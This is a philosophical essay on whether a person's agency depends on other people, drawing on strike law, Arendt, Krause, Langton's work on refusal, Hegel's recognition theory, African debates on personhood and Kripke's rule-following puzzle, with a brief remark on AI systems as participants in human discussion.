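# Does individual agency depend on the group, and what follows when AI systems take part?

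## What the claim says and what it is set against

Agency is the capacity to act, and philosophers disagree about whether a person could have it alone. Some hold that a person is an agent only among others who can join, oppose or ignore what she decides to do. Others hold that groups help people act but do not make them agents. A warehouse worker, for example, might think the night shift is paid too little and propose to her co-workers during a break that they all stop work on Friday. It seems she can form her opinion by herself. She can also choose the day, speak up, and stay at home on Friday whatever the others decide.

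A worker cannot strike by herself. If she stays at home and nobody else does, she is only absent. Section 246 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, in the British text of June 2024, defines a strike as "any concerted stoppage of work", with an exception for one other provision of the Act. When the rail company Connex tried to stop a union's ban on overtime and rest-day working, the Court of Appeal took "concerted" to mean mutually planned, according to a case note by a trade-union law firm, Thompsons' *Connex v RMT [1999] IRLR 249*.

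American judges and officials have had to consider what a person has done when she proposes group action and nobody has yet answered. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities", and the federal board that applies the Act has long held that one employee can act concertedly by trying to start group action, even with "only a speaker and a listener", as Berger recounts in *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness*. But in 2019 the board dismissed as a "gripe" one employee's comment, in front of co-workers, about a customer who tipped badly. In the later Miller Plastic case, an employee who had already talked with co-workers about COVID-19 objected to the company's plan to stay open, and every member of the board found the objection concerted. So a proposer does something before anyone joins her, though what she has done may depend on the people around her and on what has already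 happened between them.

A strike is an easy case for the thesis because everyone agrees that a strike, by definition, takes several people. The disputed claim is that a worker depends on the group in a similar way to propose, to intend and even to want, and so to be an agent at all.

### Which kind of agency

In a very broad sense, anything that acts on something else has agency, even rain falling on rock. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes several grades of it. The least demanding is the "minimal agency" that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. A minimal agent is a unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal. Bacteria qualify on this account because they keep themselves in existence by regulating their exchanges with their environment, and they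 need no mental picture of that goal to do so.

Since Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson wrote about it in the 1950s and 1960s, most of the literature has been about intentional action. Acting intentionally typically means acting for a reason, and on Davidson's early view a reason combines something the agent wants with a belief about how to get it. Many philosophers now add intentions as a separate element, because desires and beliefs alone do not explain long-term planning. The same event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. For example, someone who turns on a light intentionally may also alert a burglar without meaning to. Christian List's definition, which Fourie (2026) discusses in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, is much the same but does not presuppose a human body. It says that an agent has states that represent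 how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to deal with its environment on the basis of both.

People can also take a view of their own motives. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they can want to have a certain desire, or want not to be moved by it. Michael Bratman instead emphasizes policies about which desires to treat as giving reasons. The warehouse worker has this reflective agency if she can explain why low pay justifies a stoppage, listen to an objection, and then keep or give up her reason. Alfred Mele has objected to building such refinements into the notion of an agent. He holds that a human agent is simply a human being who acts, however defectively, and that a theory of self-government describes something more than being an agent.

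The claim that individual agency depends on the group concerns the capacity to act for reasons or purposes of one's own, not merely to cause effects, so bacteria are not a counterexample. The claim is most plausible for reasons that a person can defend, since defending a reason seems to be something one does in front of someone else. A stronger version covers all action for reasons, but infants and animals are difficult cases for it. The two versions are easy to confuse. A sound argument that a person cannot justify herself without others would not settle whether she could, without them, dig a well because she wants water.

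### Groups as agents, and agents through groups

The claim that individuals are agents only through groups is separate from the claim that groups are themselves agents. A group agent is a group, such as a court or a company, that is organised enough to have its own aims and judgements and to act on them. Someone could believe in group agents and still think that each of a company's founders would have been an agent alone on a desert island. A person can also treat all talk of a company's aims as shorthand for what its members want, while holding that no member could want anything without sharing a language with others.

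Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit made a closely related distinction in a 1992 essay, which Understanding Society's *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) summarises. They separate the dispute between atomists and holists from the one between individualists and collectivists, and think writers commonly conflate the two. An atomist, in their sense, holds that a person's beliefs, rationality and intentions are fundamentally independent of the other people in her groups. The thesis that individual agency depends on others contradicts atomism, but it does not imply that group minds exist.

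Acting together also differs from being a group agent. In an example of John Searle's, people scattered about a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. In a second case, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance performance. Only the dancers act together. Searle located the difference in each dancer's intention, which has the form "we are doing this", and he refused to posit a larger entity that has the intention for them. He therefore accepts collective action but rejects group minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, he also thinks a person can have such an intention with nobody else there, as when a man hallucinates a companion and intends that "we" push a stalled car. A strike needs people to act together in something like the dancers' way, but the strikers need not settle whether their union is an agent.

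Nor do the "others" of the thesis have to form an organised body. For some of the arguments a single listener would be enough.

### Constitutive and causal dependence

The word "depends" covers two relations, constitutive and causal. One thing depends constitutively on another when it could not exist without the other, because the other is part of what it is. Being a sister depends in this way on having, or having had, a sibling. If a woman's brother taught her to swim, her ability to swim depends on him causally, because he helped produce it. She could have learned from someone else or by trial and error, and she can still swim after he moves abroad.

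Causal dependence can be very strong without being constitutive. Even if every human agent needed other people to become one, that could still be a fact about how humans grow, like their need for food. Andrea Westlund makes a similar point about autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Feminist philosophers had criticised traditional accounts of autonomy for neglecting personal relationships. Westlund replied that most of those accounts can easily accept that relationships cause people to become and remain autonomous. On her view, autonomy is genuinely relational only if relationships help to constitute it. She argues that they do, because governing oneself involves a readiness to answer to others that has the form of a dialogue. Her strict standard also fits agency, so a defender of the thesis needs more than causal claims, which its opponents can accept.

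### Four versions of the thesis

"Agency depends on others" can mean at least four things, and any one of them could be true while the rest were false.

According to the effect claim, a deed needs other people in order to come about. If workers entered the world fully grown, with all their concepts built in, and were agents simply because of how their minds work, they would owe their capacities and thoughts to nobody. Still, none of them could hold a strike alone. Taken strictly, then, the effect claim makes deeds depend on other people, but not the capacity to act. Krause's *Agency*, which builds on Hannah Arendt, counts impact on the world as part of agency. This makes agency itself depend on uptake, which means that other people grasp what someone is trying to do and respond to it.

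The status claim is that someone counts as an agent only if others treat her as able to give reasons and answer for what she does. Law offers a model. Fourie describes legal agency as the ability of legal persons to create, alter or end rights and duties through their actions. Children have rights but generally cannot make contracts. A person gains that ability on a particular birthday, though her powers of thought hardly change overnight. If agency in general worked the same way, a hermit who had somehow raised himself, had plenty of wants and caught his own fish would not be an agent until somebody treated him as one. Only the status claim would be true of him.

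The content claim is that other people help to supply the content of wants and thoughts, meaning what they are about. Wanting to write a sonnet draws on a tradition of sonnets, though wanting water does not seem to draw on any. Suppose a being grew up unaided and is already an agent because it wants water and goes to find it. It then learns about sonnets in a town and writes one in an empty room. Other people helped to supply the content of its want, but they did not make it an agent, and it wrote the poem without them. If no want has content without other people, however, a solitary being has nothing to act for, and the content claim implies dependent agency. Even then, agency would not require recognition, since a woman whom everyone treats as furniture can still think in the language they speak.

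The remaining claim, the origin claim, is that the capacity to act for reasons develops only with other people's help. Suppose a child gets the years of care and talk she may need, grows up, and then outlives everyone she has ever known. If the origin claim is the only one of the four that is true, she still wants things and repairs her roof, and she is still an agent even though nobody is left to call her one. This is causal dependence, which most opponents of the thesis can accept. The status claim and the unlimited form of the content claim would make the capacity itself constitutively dependent. The effect claim would do so only if Krause is right about impact.

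### The opposing picture

Those who reject the thesis place agency inside the person. Krause, a critic of this view, calls it "sovereigntist". It treats agency as an inner faculty that individuals exercise by choosing intentionally and controlling what they do, though Krause concedes that nobody believes in perfect control. The most fully developed version is what philosophers call the standard theory of action, which holds that a being is an agent if it is internally organised so that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way.

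The phrase "in the right way" is needed because of cases like this one from Davidson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the weight and the danger. Having this intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement, but the movement happened to him and was not something he did. Philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what is missing. The theory's defenders look for it somewhere between the climber's intention and his hand, and the other man matters to the example only as a weight.

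Feminist critics have complained that the self in pictures like this is "atomistic", abstracted from the social relations in which people live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, their target was the idea of autonomy in Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, so it would be unfair to apply the complaint directly to the theory of action. A defender of the standard theory can accept whatever psychologists find out about upbringing. The theory also doesn't specify where beliefs and desires get their content. Davidson, whose work laid the foundation for it, thought that only creatures with a language have the relevant attitudes. A philosopher could therefore accept the causal theory and still deny that a solitary being is an agent, on the ground that it would have no beliefs or desires to cause its movements. The real opponent of the thesis is someone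 who accepts the causal theory and also claims that a mind could have such states, and could control its movements by them, even if no other mind had ever existed.

### The solitary being

One way to test that further claim is to ask whether a being that had been alone for its whole life, with no parent, teacher or other company, could be an agent. Robinson Crusoe doesn't qualify, because he grew up among people and took their language to the island. No human infant could survive without company, so the question is about what is possible in principle. If such a being could be an agent, constitutive dependence is false, even if no such being has ever existed.

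Suppose she piles up stones to keep off the wind. The wall falls, and she builds the next one with a wider base. An atomist sees an aim, a belief about walls and a correction of that belief. A defender of the content claim will ask what makes it a belief about walls, or a correction rather than just a change in what she does. On the status claim, she is not an agent if agency requires that others actually recognise her. If it requires only that others would recognise her if they turned up, she may be an agent, but then her agency does not depend on actual company. The example does not test the origin claim, because it stipulates that she developed somehow. Both sides already accept the effect claim's implication that she can build a wall but cannot go on strike.

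Intuitions about the solitary builder are weak evidence because they depend on how she is described. Saying that she "wants shelter" already grants her a want with a content, which is most of what is in dispute, while describing only her movements makes her look like a mechanism. The test is still useful because it shows what an argument for the thesis would have to establish, namely that she could not be an agent at all, not merely that she would be unlikely or badly off.

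If agency or wants depend on a collective, it matters who or what takes part in it. AI systems now contribute to many human conversations. A participant here is anything whose contributions others answer and build on in forming shared categories, aims or plans, and it need not be an agent. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the standard for moral agency. Even if that is right, AI systems could still influence what people come to want.

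## The argument that a deed needs other people's response

The effect claim owes most to the political theorist Hannah Arendt. *The Human Condition* (Arendt, 1958) divides what people do into labour, which keeps the body alive; work, which makes lasting things such as tables; and action, which is what people do and say among one another. Arendt allows that a solitary being could labour and make things, though she writes that someone who built a world only he lived in would be more like a minor god than a human being. But she thinks nobody can even imagine action outside human society, and writes that "to be isolated is to be deprived of the capacity to act".

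Arendt's "action" is narrower than acting for reasons. A man who catches a fish for his supper acts for a reason, but not in her sense. So her remark about isolation does not yet settle anything about agency in general.

### One person begins and others finish

Arendt points out that Greek and Latin each had two verbs for acting, one meaning to begin something or set it in motion and the other meaning to carry it through. She takes this as a sign that an action has two parts, a beginning that one person makes and an achievement in which many join. Over time the verb for carrying through became the ordinary word for acting, while in politics the verb for beginning came to mean leading or ruling. Arendt thinks a mistake came with this change. Unlike Agamemnon, who was a king among other kings at Troy, a ruler who only gives orders can claim for himself what his followers achieved, and people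 start to believe in a strong man who is powerful because he stands alone.

Arendt has a better argument than the history of two verbs, which is weak evidence about what action is. Her argument concerns what happens after someone begins to act. A carpenter has a model in mind and can compare the finished table with it. But someone who makes a proposal puts it to people with plans of their own, and each of their responses is a new action that sets off others. Arendt therefore thinks that action almost never achieves its purpose. The person who began is the hero of the resulting story but not its author, and nobody fully knows what that person did until the story is over.

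Krause turns this into an argument about agency itself. In her view, agency is half initiative, which means starting something, and half impact. Among people, the impact depends on how others interpret the initiative and respond, and she holds that their response is part of the deed, not just something that follows it. If so, agency depends on other people because their response is part of what agency is.

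Most of this is hard to deny about deeds, but the step from deeds to agency is doubtful. An archer can't hit a target unless there is one, but the target isn't part of her skill. Krause builds efficacy into agency partly for a political reason. She wants people to answer for harms, such as climate change, that they help cause without intending or controlling them, and she thinks they won't while they equate agency with choice and control. That may be a good reason to widen what people answer for, but it doesn't show that someone whose efforts fail has lost the capacity to make them.

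### The lecturer, the fundraiser and the writer

Krause's first example is her own teaching. When she steps up to the lectern at the start of a course, her students see what she is trying to do and respond accordingly. If they didn't, she could still stand there and talk, but she would not have begun the course. She thinks privileged people seldom notice this dependence because others nearly always respond to them, so she looks at people who often don't get that response.

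As a college student, Krause raised money door to door in a rich white suburb of Boston. One evening a young black colleague, whom she calls David, sauntered up late to the car, and the manager told him he could at least have run. David answered that if he ran in that neighbourhood, people would think he had stolen a television, and the manager would have to pick him up from the police station. Krause concludes that for David, arousing suspicion was part of the act of running, not a separate result of it.

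The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. David knew how the neighbours would see a running black man, weighed this against his manager's impatience, and walked. He acted for a good reason. The neighbours' prejudice deprived him of an option that a white fundraiser had, which was to run to a car. That is a serious loss, but he still chose for himself among the options he had left.

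Krause's literary cases are harder to assess. The black narrator of Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man* keeps starting things that the people around him misunderstand, because racism prevents them from seeing who he is. James Baldwin wrote that people reacted by reflex to the colour of his skin, and he kept finding that he had "done" things he never intended. Krause calls these failures of agency. Yet she doesn't think agency fails whenever an action has effects the person didn't intend. Oedipus killed his father and slept with his mother without knowing it, and she agrees with him that these were his deeds. She also says that a woman who grips her handbag without thinking when a black man approaches is an agent of racism.

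Krause argues that Baldwin is not the agent of what people said he did, since unjust inequality hid him from others, so that even on reflection he could not recognize himself in the results. This seems right, but it relies on more than impact, because it requires comparing what others made of Baldwin's conduct with what he was trying to do. He must therefore have had an aim before anyone responded.

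Krause extends the argument to physical things. A speaker needs air to carry her voice, and a baker needs yeast. Following the ecologist Aldo Leopold, she adds that the settlers of the American South and Midwest needed soil that happened to grow bluegrass after they had burned and ploughed it. If everything a deed needs to succeed is part of agency, other people are part of it in the same way as yeast. Krause accepts that agency is spread over things too, but says that agents differ from yeast because they can respond to norms, meaning ideas about what ought to be. But then the baker is an agent because of an ability she has, and the yeast and the customers only affect how much she achieves with it.

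### When "no" fails to refuse

Rae Langton's work on refusal gives the effect claim a stronger example, because here the response seems to determine which act a person performs, as well as how it turns out. She builds on J. L. Austin, who showed that people often do things by saying things, as when they promise or bet. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, compares such acts with the legal powers that H. L. A. Hart described. Some laws forbid things, and breaking them violates a duty. Others enable people to do what they otherwise couldn't, such as make a will or marry. Someone who fails to meet the conditions for a will produces what Hart called a "nullity" and Austin called a "misfire", but she violates no duty. Similarly, before British law changed in 2013 and 2014, two men who went through every step of a wedding would still not have been married.

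Langton thinks that social conventions confer similar powers in everyday speech. She and Jennifer Hornsby had earlier applied this to sexual refusal. Mari Mikkola's *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal* (2011) summarises their argument. A woman says "No!" and means to refuse. Refusing requires uptake, and pornography may have created conditions in which her "No!" does not count as a refusal. If so, her attempt to refuse misfires. Parlanti (2021) describes this as losing the capacity to refuse at all. If a man instead understands that she is refusing and forces her anyway, she has refused and he overrides her refusal.

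Alexander Bird replied that refusing doesn't require uptake, and Mikkola defends Langton and Hornsby against him. Ordinary examples give Bird some support. If a guest writes to decline an invitation and the letter gets lost, she seems to have declined without the host finding out. Daniel Jacobson objected that if the woman has not refused, it becomes harder to say that the man raped her. Hornsby and Langton answered that a failed refusal is not consent. *Whose Uptake Matters* (Harrison and Tanter, 2024) discusses a related worry about theories on which the listener's uptake largely determines what the speaker did. If a man could undo a refusal by misunderstanding it, he might also be able to turn it into consent, which a theory should not allow.

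A will is valid if it meets the law's conditions, whether or not the heirs understand it. If refusing works the same way, "no" counts as a refusal because speakers share a practice, and one man's failure to understand cannot cancel it. Refusing would still depend on the community that keeps up the practice, but not on the particular man who hears it. Langton doesn't settle the matter, since she admits that she has yet to give an account of the social rules behind ordinary speech acts. On either version, the woman has lost the power to do one particular thing with words. She had her reasons for refusing and meant to refuse, which is a large part of why the failure wrongs her.

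### Four responses to one proposal

Losing an outcome is different from losing one's standing with other people, as the strike example shows. Suppose the warehouse worker makes her proposal in the break room on Tuesday.

If her co-workers agree, the loading bay is empty on Friday, and thirty people have carried through a strike that she began. *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically* (Ohly, 2024) gives strikes as an example of what Arendt means by action. Unlike a carpenter making a table, the worker does not control what the strike becomes. By Thursday the others may have added a demand about the heating, and on Friday afternoon they can vote to go back to work without asking her. She can truthfully say that she started the strike, but if she says that she shut the warehouse, she makes the ruler's mistake of claiming as her own what the group did.

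Now suppose that her co-workers argue with her. One thinks the company will dismiss them all, another thinks the pay is fair, and on Friday everyone turns up. She has had none of the effect she wanted. But by giving her reasons to change her mind, they have treated her as someone with a will of her own. A locked gate would also have stopped her, but a gate can't disagree with anyone. *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* (Pippin, 2008) traces this contrast to J. G. Fichte, who wrote about it in 1796. When another person rejects my claim to a piece of land, rather than merely standing in my way, my wanting the land becomes a demand on him. Such opposition gives a person the recognition that the status claim requires but denies her the result that the effect claim requires.

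Some opposition gives her less. A supervisor who hears about the plan might quietly change the rota so that she and her closest friends are off on Friday anyway. He has taken her intentions into account only as he would the weather, and he has said nothing she could answer. Arendt has something like this in mind when she writes about war. Where people are simply for or against one another, she thinks, speech becomes just a means to an end and no longer shows who anyone is.

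The worker might also speak and find that nobody looks up. Her co-workers go on talking about football as they would if a radio were playing in the corner. Nothing they do depends on her wanting anything, whereas an opponent at least has to work out what she wants. But they disregard her will completely only if they are really not paying attention. If they have agreed not to speak to her because she crossed a picket line last year, they are punishing her, and so treating her as someone with a will of her own.

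It also leaves her without power as Arendt understands it. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power is Lost* (2013), William Dixon explains that for Arendt power exists only while people speak and act together, and that nobody can store it for an emergency. But she has not lost her standing as an agent, since being ignored in one break room does not change how her landlord or her children treat her. The status claim applies only when the neglect is much more thorough.

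A misunderstanding is more complicated. Her co-workers think she is joking about a long weekend and laugh, while a manager passing the door hears a threat and writes it down. They all credit her with a will, but the wrong one. If other people's response settles what she did, it is hard to say what she did, because the two responses conflict. She can also correct her co-workers. When she tells them she is serious, the laughter stops, and it is hard to explain what she is correcting unless she had already meant something. On Pippin's reading of Hegel, however, other people can also correct her. If somebody asks whether she would really give up a day's pay and she finds that she wouldn't, she was wrong about her own intention and needed another person to show her.

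### Being an agent as a social status

The most famous source of the status claim is the story of master and slave in G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people meet, and each wants the other to acknowledge him as free and independent. They fight, and each risks his life to show that he cares about more than survival. If one kills the other, he gains nothing, since a dead man cannot acknowledge anybody. So one of them gives in out of fear and becomes the other's slave. The slave now defers to the master, but his deference is worth very little to the master, who does not respect him. Meanwhile, the slave begins to see something of himself in the things he makes. Hegel's point is that recognition succeeds only when it is mutual.

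Read as history, the story could not show that recognition turns people into agents, because both men already want something badly enough to fight for it. Pippin finds a more general argument in Hegel. An action is the kind of event for which we can ask someone's reasons. What can count as a reason depends partly on the agent's society, so what gave Antigone a reason to act could not have counted in the same way for Cordelia in *King Lear*. The agent's own account of what she did is not final either, because people exaggerate how committed they are and misdescribe their own conduct. Pippin compares an intention to an artist's plan, which is rather indefinite at first and becomes definite as the work takes shape. Other people's response helps determine what the deed was. Pippin concludes that for Hegel being an agent is an "achieved social status", like being a citizen or a professor. Different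 societies establish this status in different ways, and no independent fact about agency makes one of them right.

Taken literally, the comparison with citizens implies that a person does not lose her agency merely because the people in front of her overlook her. A citizen whom a border guard turns away by mistake is still a citizen, because the law makes her one. A person would lose her agency if the institutions that confer it withdrew it, as a state can strip someone of citizenship. But a stateless woman can still make plans and cross a border at night. The dispute is about what would similarly remain of someone whom no institution treated as an agent, and the comparison does not settle that.

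Pippin partly answers the question in a note, where he says that being able to act on a reason is enough to make a deed free in a general sense. Only the full realisation of freedom requires reasons that a society actually accepts. He adds elsewhere that Hegel's theory of recognition is not primarily about how a self forms or how people become aware of themselves. These points make the thesis weaker and much more believable, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that being an agent at all is a status like being a professor.

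Timothy Brownlee, in a review of *Hegel's Practical Philosophy*, doubts that recognition between people has as large a role in Hegel's later work as Pippin says. He thinks Pippin's interpretation works better as a reconstruction of Hegel than as a report of what Hegel wrote. He also argues that "person" and "subject" are different kinds of concept from "father", "co-worker" and "citizen", and that Hegel uses them to show that modern institutions are legitimate. If that is right, the status claim has a problem, because it would be odd to judge institutions by how they treat persons if those same institutions decided who was a person.

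### Menkiti and Gyekye on persons

African philosophers have debated a similar claim about persons. In a 1984 essay, "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought", the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti started from John Mbiti's formula "I am because we are" and argued that people become persons over the years, as the community takes them in through its rites and they meet their obligations to it. Having reason, will or memory is not enough. In his view, an elder is more fully a person than a child, and some people fail to become persons.

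The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought this gave the community too large a role in making a person. He agreed that human beings are social by nature and that relationships make up part of who someone is. But he held that people are also by nature able to reason, judge right and wrong, and choose, and that a community helps its members develop these capacities but doesn't create them. Gyekye also pointed out that people can examine the values they grew up with and reject some of them, which would be hard to explain if the community had made the whole person. He called his position moderate communitarianism.

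Menkiti's view of personhood does not extend easily to agency. When he says that someone can fail at being a person, he means that she neglects what she owes to others, and only an agent can neglect an obligation. So his account seems to require that human beings be agents before they become persons. He could reply that a community holds a child answerable for a little more each year, and that becoming an agent is mostly a matter of becoming answerable. Gyekye's position suggests the response that holding a child answerable makes a difference only if the child can understand and adjust. Both can accept that a human being who grew up outside any community would lack a great deal, but they disagree about whether the capacities left to her would come from the community at all.

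### Trying, and building alone

An old objection to the effect claim is that a person has already acted when she tries. William James described a patient who had no feeling in his arm. While the man's eyes were shut, someone held the arm still and asked him to raise it. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised that it had not moved. It seems natural to say that he did something, namely try. Hornsby argued in her 1980 book *Actions* that every action is an event of trying. She later defended, with Langton, the view that refusing needs a hearer, but she can consistently say that a woman whose refusal misfires has still acted.

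Krause would count such an attempt as initiative, which is only half of agency on her account. Pippin replies more subtly that to express an intention is to make a pledge, whose content and credibility stay open until the person starts to carry it out. Someone can sincerely declare that she will lead a strike and still be indulging in a fantasy. This is true of plenty of resolutions, but it doesn't support the effect claim much. The warehouse worker starts to carry out her pledge when she speaks up, and she carries it further if she stays at home on Friday. Her own conduct tests the pledge, whether or not anyone joins her. The objection therefore defeats the effect claim as a claim about the capacity to act.

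The solitary builder is a problem even for someone who insists that agency requires an impact on the world, because her wall keeps off the wind without anyone else taking part. Krause concedes in a note that she can flip a light switch without any social uptake, and claims only that a great deal of social and political action needs it. Arendt grants that a solitary being could make things, but says that even a hermit lives in a world that gives evidence of other people's presence, and that making things does not reveal who the maker is. The first point is about actual hermits, who have not always been alone, and the second is about identity. Neither shows that a being who had always been alone could not build a wall for a reason.

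A defender of the status claim could offer another reply, using Pippin's distinction between acting purposively, as animals do, and acting for a purpose that one has evaluated and affirmed. Perhaps the builder only does what animals do, since she has never had to tell anyone why she made the base wider. This reply depends on whether she could assess a reason she had never put into words for anyone, which is a question about the content of her thoughts, not the effects of her deed. Hegel's slave is an awkward example for the reply, because he learns something about himself from the things he shapes while the master does not recognise him. But he works under the master's orders, so he is not a solitary builder either.

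### The slave whom nobody recognises

Actual slavery is a more serious problem for the status claim. Enslaved people planned escapes, slowed down work and bargained over small privileges in societies that denied them nearly every kind of standing. Slaveholders used patrols and passes because they knew that the people they enslaved could act on their own plans, as tools cannot. In 1788 James Madison set out the southern case on representation in *Federalist* No. 54, and observed that the law treated slaves as property when owners sold them and as moral persons when it punished them for violence.

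A defender of the argument could fairly reply that these people did have recognition, from one another and, in a grudging and cruel form, from the law that punished them. This reply also shows that the people who withhold recognition need not be the ones whose recognition counts. But the law's recognition cannot explain how slaves were able to choose, because the law punished them for choices they had already made. Suppose a man escapes into a swamp and everyone who knew him comes to believe that he is dead. He still decides where to sleep each night, and has reasons for his decision, so it would be very strange to say that he stopped being an agent once everyone thought he was dead.

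Arendt writes that all men are capable of deed and word, but that most of them, including the slaves of antiquity, do not live in the public space where deeds and words appear to others. She reports that, in the Greek view, slaves had the faculty of speech but lacked a way of life in which speech made sense. Ohly similarly concludes from her work that people can dehumanise others only by ignoring the place those others already have among human beings. On this reading, slaves keep the capacity to act but lose the setting in which their deeds could count, and this is part of the injustice of slavery.

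Pippin knows the status claim can look as if it "gets everything backwards", since we normally say that people deserve recognition because of what they are. He answers that Hegel does not treat every exchange of respect as genuine. Everyone in a society might give and accept the expected gestures, and be content with them, but there would be no real recognition if it was not mutual. Hegel can therefore criticise slavery without appealing to some hidden fact about slaves. The master's position undermines itself because he wants acknowledgement from someone whose judgement he refuses to respect. This is a good criticism of masters, but it leaves out a complaint that a slave might reasonably make, which is that he was somebody the whole time. It is hard to see how that could be true if being somebody were a status that his society had not given him.

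### Who recognises first?

Only agents can recognise others, and this creates a regress. Suppose that Anna is an agent only because Ben recognises her. Ben must then be an agent too, so he also needs someone to recognise him. If that person is Clara, she needs someone to recognise her as well. The series either goes back for ever, stops at someone who was an agent without anybody's recognition, or returns to Anna. It cannot go back for ever, because there have not always been people. If it stops at an agent whom nobody recognised, the status claim is false. Hegel's defenders generally accept the remaining option, the circle, because they think recognition is mutual and neither side has to come first.

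Circular dependence need not be vicious. Two people who marry become spouses at the same moment, and the founders of a city can become its first citizens together. But in both cases people give each other a new status by using an ability they already had. The bride could say yes before she was a wife, and the founders could make an agreement before they were citizens. Fichte's idea of a summons also depends on a prior ability. As Pippin describes it, another person's challenge changes how I relate to my own desires. It can do this only if I understand that it is a challenge, which a stone or a sleeping man would not.

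The best reply to the regress appeals to upbringing. Parents talk to babies as though they had reasons long before they do, and the babies gradually come to have them. Each generation is recognised by the one before it, and the ability may have developed so slowly that there was never a first agent, just as there was never a first speaker of French. This stops the regress, but only by replacing the status claim with the origin claim, which is merely causal. Children also talk to dolls much as parents talk to babies, but the dolls never come to have reasons, so the baby must contribute something.

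Ohly thinks this is a matter of logic. He argues that a child can become an individual among others only because it is already one, and that if it began as a blank, it would remain whatever its surroundings made of it. This goes too far, because causes often produce new capacities, and a blank might in principle develop into something that could later resist its surroundings. The regress supports only the more modest point that nobody can take up recognition without already being able to respond to it as more than a noise or a push. How much thought that ability takes, and whether anyone could have those thoughts without a shared language, is a separate question, and a good answer to it could still rescue the thesis.

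## The argument that wants and concepts come from a shared language

A thought can be about something only if there is a difference between being right about it and only seeming to be right. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked where this difference comes from, and some of his readers have concluded that it comes from other people. On this view, which is the content claim in its unlimited form, a being that had always been alone could never be mistaken about anything, so it would have no real beliefs or definite wants.

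### How a word can have a wrong use

Suppose a woman writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and continues with 12, 14, 16. If her rule is to add 2, this is correct, and 13, 19, 20 would have been a mistake. But her first five numbers fit any number of rules. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke turned this into a challenge from an imaginary sceptic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. The woman has never added numbers as large as 57. She is now asked for 68 plus 57 and says 125. The sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant "quus". Quus gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should have said 5.

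Kripke grants that this suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about her should make it false, and he cannot find one. All her past answers fit both functions. She may say that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant something that differs from counting when the heaps are large.

Kripke has three objections to the reply that she means plus because she would give the sum if anyone asked. First, she would die before she could answer questions about enormous numbers, so what she would say cannot settle what she means in those cases. Second, someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 and 19 make 28, and the reply implies that this person has correctly worked out some other function rather than made a mistake. Third, we can know what a person would say without knowing what she ought to say.

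The puzzle matters for agency because it extends beyond the word "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beliefs, intentions and desires also have conditions that the world can meet or fail to meet. A man who wants a Bolivar Number 3 cigar does not get what he wants if somebody hands him a Café Crème. If no fact about a person could settle what she means by a word, it seems that no fact could settle what she wants either, and then she would have no purposes to act for.

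Kripke's answer, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for such a fact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, he asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means plus. They are entitled if her answers agree often enough with the ones they are inclined to give. A customer can trust a grocer to mean five by "five" because the grocer counts out apples as the customer would. But if we consider a person by herself, we have only her confidence to go on. Whatever seems right to her then counts as right, so the word "right" has no use.

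This answer leaves the community facing the same puzzle. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a community is finite too, so all the answers its members would ever give also fit some function that differs from addition for numbers too large for any of them to add. If agreement is the only test, whatever seems right to the whole community is right. The sceptic can also ask what makes people follow the rule "say that someone means plus when her answers agree with ours" and not a deviant one. If a lone individual has no answer to the puzzle, the group has none either. So a solution that works for the group may also work for the individual, unless being in a group adds something besides more people who are inclined to say 125.

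### Crusoe from birth

In 1954 A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees debated whether someone could invent a language alone. Ayer imagined a Robinson Crusoe left on his island as a baby, before he could talk, and raised by an animal. Ayer saw no contradiction in supposing that this Crusoe names the things around him. He thought Crusoe would be justified in using a word if he saw that a thing had the features he meant the word to describe.

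Rhees thought this begged the question. *Discussions of a Private Language* (Munz, 2024) includes an undated note in which Rhees says he cannot see what would decide whether such a speaker was following his rule. In his published reply, Rhees argued that in a private language every use of a word would also be a definition of it. The speaker could then never use a word wrongly, and it would make no difference what he said.

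Rhees's objection is strong when the word stands for a sensation. Wittgenstein described a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain feeling, and who can check the entry only against his impression that the feeling is the same as before. But the encyclopedia entry *Private Language Problem* distinguishes a language that only one person could understand from one that only one person happens to speak, and notes that even if the first is impossible, an isolated person might still invent words for physical objects. Say that Crusoe scratches a mark on every tree whose fruit has made him ill. One morning he finds the mark on a tree he has eaten from safely for years, remembers that he made it at dusk, when he could hardly see, and realizes without anyone's help that he marked the wrong tree.

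In lecture notes from the 1940s that Munz quotes, Wittgenstein wrote that a name needs a technique for using it, and that the technique can be private in the way a sewing machine can be, which only means that nobody else knows about it. The machine must still resemble other sewing machines to deserve the name. By that standard, Crusoe's marks might well count as a language, because he uses them much as other people use labels.

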